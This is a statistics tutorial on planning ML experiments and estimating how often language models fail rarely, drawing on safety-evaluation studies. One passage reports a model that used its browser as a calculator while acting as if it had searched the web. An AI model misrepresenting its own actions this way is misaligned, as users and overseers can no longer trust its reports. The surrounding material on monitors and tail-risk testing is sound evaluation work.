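The simplest way to avoid extra false positives from repeated testing is to fix the number of runs in advance. A researcher who wants the option of stopping early can plan when to test the results and use a stricter threshold for every test. Testing halfway and at the end, with a threshold of 0.029 each time, keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Five tests require a threshold of about 0.016 each. If the planned batch ends with p = 0.08, the result to report is the confidence interval. Further runs can follow as a new experiment, with its own plan and a test on the new runs alone.

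Stopping once the estimate is precise enough does much less harm, because the rule doesn't depend on which method is ahead.

### Many comparisons without correction

In Koyluoglu's ten batch configurations, the gains of 2.01 and 2.07 points both exceed the 1.56-point threshold for a single comparison. But ten comparisons of identical methods would produce at least one difference above that threshold 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 2.25 points, which neither gain reaches. The 2.01-point gain has separate support from three new seeds per method, run in the same configuration at one shared learning rate. They gave a gain of 1.73 points, which is 2.6 standard errors from zero with σ = 0.80.

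Holm's procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's and controls the same error rate. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m* for *m* comparisons, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose four variants of a method give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20 against a baseline. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for every comparison, so only the first result is significant. Under Holm's procedure the first two are significant, because 0.015 is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, and testing stops at the third because 0.03 is above 0.05/2 = 0.025.

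It is better to name one main comparison in advance and label all others as exploratory. When *k* variants share one baseline, the baseline should ideally get √k times as many runs as each variant, because its error affects every comparison. With four variants and 30 runs, giving the baseline ten runs and each variant five makes the variance of each comparison 10% lower than giving all of them six.

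### A complete design for two training recipes

In this example with invented numbers, a laboratory is deciding whether to switch from recipe A to recipe B for fine-tuning a model. It would switch for a gain of 3 points on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 questions.

1. *Tune both recipes.* Each gets eight trials on a separate validation set. The researcher then freezes the settings and software versions.
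2. *Run a pilot.* Six replicates of each recipe, laid out exactly like the main batch, test the whole pipeline. The researcher also checks in the logs that the new component of recipe B actually runs. The runs vary around their own recipe's average with a standard deviation of 2.0 points.
3. *Choose the number of runs.* The pilot has ten degrees of freedom, and an 80% upper confidence bound on the standard deviation is about 2.5 points. The power formula then gives 11 runs per recipe for 80% power, and a twelfth allows for estimating the noise.
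4. *Write the plan.* It names 12 pairs, a paired t-test on the 12 differences as the only main test, and the rule for failed runs. The six pilot pairs count towards the 12 because the plan said so from the start and only the spread influenced the number of runs. This raises the false-positive rate slightly, and a stricter researcher would start afresh.
5. *Lay out the batch.* Each pair of runs shares a machine and a set of random streams, and a coin toss decides which recipe goes first. Every trained model answers the same 1,000 questions once.
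6. *Analyse the runs.* Each trained model contributes one score, and each pair contributes one difference.

The table for the paper could look like this:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs planned and counted | 12 | 12 | 12 pairs |
| Restarted after a machine fault | 1 | 0 | |
| Average score | 70.9 | 73.5 | 2.6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Lowest and highest | 67.4, 74.3 | 69.6, 77.0 | −1.2, 6.7 |
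| 95% interval for the average | 69.6 to 72.2 | 72.0 to 75.0 | 1.1 to 4.1 |

The paired test gives p = 0.003, so recipe B is very probably better on this benchmark. The gain could be smaller or larger than 3 points, because the interval extends well to both sides of that value. The laboratory might still switch if B costs the same to train. Alongside the table, the paper should give the 24 individual scores, the seeds, the number of tuning trials and any other comparisons the researchers made.

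### The same design for two agents

A comparison of two finished agents repeats passes over the benchmark instead of training runs. Suppose the benchmark has 500 tasks and a gain of 3 points would matter. A pilot in which each agent attempts 50 random tasks three times can expose broken tools and estimate the attempt variance. If that variance is 0.11, one pass has a standard deviation of √(0.11/500), or 1.5 points, and the power formula gives four passes per agent. A fifth adds a useful safety margin. The evaluator shuffles the tasks and alternates the two agents on the same machines, so that an overloaded server affects both.

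Each task then has a success rate for each agent and a difference between the two. If agent A averages 60.2% and agent B 64.0%, the 95% interval for the difference on these 500 tasks, which reflects only the noise between attempts, is 2.0 to 5.6 points. The interval for similar tasks in general is computed from the spread of the 500 differences. If their standard deviation is 38 points, it runs from 0.5 to 7.1 points, and it would be wider if many tasks came from the same few projects.

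The evaluator should also check how much each agent's score moved between passes. If it moved far more than 1.5 points, tasks in the same pass probably failed together, and a t-test on each agent's five pass scores is the safer analysis for these 500 tasks.

The comparison should include costs and a simple baseline. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, an agent without retrieval tools beat the version that had them, both in score and in score per dollar.

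## How many runs it takes to find rare behaviour and occasional failures

The example design for comparing two training recipes uses 12 runs of each, which is enough to detect a 3-point gain in the average score. It is much worse at detecting occasional severe failures. If a recipe fails severely in one run in ten, there is a 28% chance that none of its 12 runs will fail this way.

Power formulas don't help with rare failures because they start from a standard deviation, and a sample without failures doesn't show how much failures would add to it. Rare failures also hardly change an average. The failure rate of a model that leaks a password once in 10,000 attempts is only 0.01 percentage points higher than that of a model that never does, although their owners would care a great deal about the difference. It is more useful to ask how many attempts without a failure would be good evidence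 that failures are rare.

### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *q* of runs and the runs are independent. One run misses it with probability 1 − q, two runs with probability (1 − q)², and *n* runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
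|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 2% | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 90% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 99% | 2,995 |

Seeing a failure once takes far fewer runs than measuring how often it happens. One failure in eight runs gives a 95% interval for the rate of 0.3% to 53%. A researcher who stops at the first failure and divides one by the number of runs will also tend to overestimate the rate. If the true rate is 10%, this estimate averages 26%.

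### The rule of three

The same formula gives an upper bound when no failures turn up. After *n* clean attempts, the bound is the largest *q* that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time, so (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.00. For small *q*, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, and therefore

95% upper bound on q ≈ 3/n

If 300 attempts produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero up to it.

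Testing for failures that matter only at a very large scale takes an impractical number of attempts. Ruling out a rate of one in 10 million takes 30 million clean attempts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a failure this rare is unlikely to appear in a million simulated conversations. The chance is about 10%, yet a billion real conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

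The rule applies to independent attempts, and what counts as independent depends on the claim. Ten thousand clean attempts by one trained model put that model's failure rate below 0.03%, but they count as a single attempt for a claim about its training method. For that claim, the exact formula with n = 1 gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative.

### Prompts that differ in risk

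Two models can both fail on 1% of attempts but spread those failures differently across prompts. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. If a tester picks ten prompts at random and makes 100 attempts at each, model A will almost certainly fail at least once. Model B has an 82% chance of never failing, which is the chance that none of its risky prompts is among the ten. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the rule of three would put model B's failure rate below 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate.

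If the tester instead tries 1,000 random prompts once each, the rule is valid for both models, however much the prompts differ. However, only repeated attempts at the same prompt can show that model B's failures all come from a few prompts.

The beta-binomial model, which Luettgau and colleagues fitted to agents' results, describes this spread with two numbers, *a* and *b*. The prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with an average of a/(a + b). When both numbers are well below 1, most prompts have rates close to 0 or 1. A new prompt passes its first attempt with probability b/(a + b). Each pass is evidence that the prompt is a safe one, so after *j* passes the chance of another is (b + j)/(a + b + j). Multiplying these chances gives the probability of *k* clean attempts in a row:

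b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The intraclass correlation between attempts at the same prompt is 1/(a + b + 1). Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.74 on programming problems, which corresponds to a + b = 0.35. This is consistent with their fitted values of a and b, which are both far below 1.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, collected data that can test the model. They gave 5,694 safety prompts to two small language models, five times each in one experiment and 150 times each in a separate one. Another language model judged every answer. The last two rows of the table show predictions made from only the five-answer results.

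| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 answers each | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 answers each | 1,554 | 290 |
| Predicted for 150 answers if all prompts were equally risky | 5,694 | about 3,490 |
| Predicted for 150 answers by the beta-binomial model | about 1,460 | about 210 |

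Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate accurately, but with more answers the number of prompts known to fail doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other. The beta-binomial prediction was 6% too low for Qwen and 28% too low for Gemma, which had only 84 failing prompts to fit. Predictions that assumed every prompt was equally likely to fail were off by a factor of 4 for Qwen and 12 for Gemma.

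The model can fail if the beta curve has the wrong shape. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers found the beta curve too rigid for success rates on hard problems and used a scaled version instead.

Some prompts produce a failure only after thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

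### How many answers per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) tested four language models on about 90 safety prompts. One phase imitated an ordinary benchmark, with three answers per prompt at temperature zero. The other took 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, plus smaller samples at higher temperatures.

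With three answers per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3n E4B scored 0.978. With 100 answers per prompt, 7.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers and 19.5% of Gemma's counted as failures. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times hides large differences between models.

More answers alone can't explain the change, because averaging three answers instead of 100 doesn't bias the score upward. Gemma's 100-answer results amount to a score of about 0.88 on the benchmark's scale, which gives half marks for an evasive answer. Chance in 270 answers explains a gap of perhaps 3 points from that, not 10. The scoring, or something else, probably differed between the phases. Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, and excluding those lowers its rate to 1.7%, while Gemma's stays at 19.5%.

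Broadwater also reports that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. This is believable for an average over many prompts when failures are common. With 90 prompts and 50 answers each, sampling noise adds at most about 0.4 points to the standard error of a 7.8% rate. For a single prompt, it depends on the rate:

| True failure rate of one prompt | Chance of no failure in 20 answers | Chance of no failure in 50 answers |
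|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% |

Even at a rate of 20%, an estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of 5.7 points. Measuring a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.2 points takes about 2,500 answers. A flat running average is also poor evidence that an estimate has settled, since the 50th answer can move the average by at most 2 points. If a prompt fails once in 1,000 attempts, its estimated failure rate will usually stay at zero for all 50 answers and look stable.

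Broadwater also warns that shared server conditions may correlate repeated answers and make the uncertainty look too small.

A tester who can't collect 150 answers for every prompt can concentrate on the prompts most likely to fail. In the later study, 4,923 prompts produced no failures in five answers each from Qwen, but 790 of them failed in the deeper test. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the remaining prompts for each model by their wording and their similarity to prompts that had already failed. The top tenth contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Both figures are better than the 10% expected from a random tenth, but most of the hidden failures were still outside the top tenth.

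### When the judge makes mistakes

If a judge catches a share *r* of failures and finds none in *n* answers, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(r × n). Broadwater and Broadwater's judge caught 76% of the failures in 200 answers that one of the researchers also scored by hand. If it found no failures in 1,000 answers, the bound would therefore be 0.39% instead of 0.30%.

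False alarms do more damage when failures are rare. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest work through a case in which 0.1% of items truly break a rule. A judge that wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless items then makes about half of all flags false. With *f* as the false-alarm rate, the standard correction is

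true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *f*. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value would take about 25,000 harmless answers checked by people.

This makes the count of hidden failures for Gemma less reliable. The deeper test found 214 failing prompts among the 5,610 that had passed the first five attempts. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 4,000, false alarms alone would produce about 206 such prompts, and 200 hand-scored answers are too few to rule out a rate that low. The failures did cluster among similar prompts, which random false alarms would not do, but a judge can also repeat a mistake on similar prompts. Having people read every flagged answer would show which failures were real, but it would not find the failures that the judge missed.

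A monitor may also report no failures because it cannot detect them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed 100 conversations with their company's food-ordering agent. The automatic check passed all of them, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. By the rule of three, the check catches at most 13% of such defects. But it was coded to respond only to crashes and a few fixed conditions, and it did not use the quality scores from the company's own AI judge. Testing a monitor on planted failures would reveal this kind of fault before anyone relied on it.

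### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

When the prompts with the highest failure rates cause most of the risk, their failure rates in a small test may help predict the failure rate of the worst prompt in a much larger collection. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops a method based on this idea. The method starts by measuring each prompt's failure probability *p*, even when it is tiny. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that −ln *p* for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

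Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability p = 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 with p = 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so −ln p falls by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, −ln p is 3.1 for 10,000 prompts and 2.0 for 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 5% and 13%. In practice, the method fits a line through the ten highest values in the test.

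Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated up to 100,000 prompts per topic, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared them with the highest probability among the remaining prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off.

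Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling, but real failures can take many forms. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one prompt would fail more than half the time. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, but people trying to break a model will change their approach.

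Estimating tiny probabilities by ordinary sampling takes many runs. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. They estimated failure rates near one in 10,000 from 500 answers, while 500 ordinary answers would contain no failures 95% of the time. They checked their estimates against rates measured from 10,000 ordinary answers, but those rates are themselves imprecise for failures this rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a related method on small models against more reliable reference values, for events as rare as one in a billion. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a prompt's risk by several powers of ten, so a precise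 estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI put their forecasts to a harder test by comparing them with real use after release. They took earlier conversations with users, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the later rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation differed from the real product, and simulating more conversations would have made the estimate more precise without correcting that error. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, but the simulation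 was better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

### When some training runs collapse

Occasional training failures produce results with two peaks, one for the runs that worked and one for those that collapsed. The three Greek scores may be an example. Three draws from a single normal distribution would be at least as lopsided only about 4% of the time, but a pattern noticed in results already collected needs confirming with new runs. If a third of runs fail, eight new runs would probably include at least one more collapse.

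Suppose 15 of 20 runs score about 76.3 and the other five about 68.3. The average is 74.3 with a standard deviation of about 3.6, although no run scored near 74. A better report gives the number of low-scoring runs, 5 of 20, with its Wilson interval of 11% to 47%, then the average and spread within each group. It should also plot every run and include the overall average, because that is the expected score of a single training run.

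Separating successful runs from collapsed ones can greatly reduce the number of runs some comparisons need. If the successful runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about five successful runs per method are enough to detect a 2-point gain among them, while a comparison that mixes the two groups needs about 51 runs per method. But comparing only successful runs can mislead, because a method that makes weak runs collapse removes them from the successful group and raises that group's average, even if it improves nothing.

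Comparing how often two methods collapse takes many runs. Distinguishing a collapse rate of one in three from one in ten needs about 45 runs per method for 80% power. With 20 runs per method, even 6 collapses against 1 gives p = 0.09 in an exact test.

The plan for the batch should define what counts as a collapse, preferably by a symptom other than the final score. In the Greek study, that symptom could be missing answer lines. Researchers can then count the symptom in every run and check whether it predicts the low scores.
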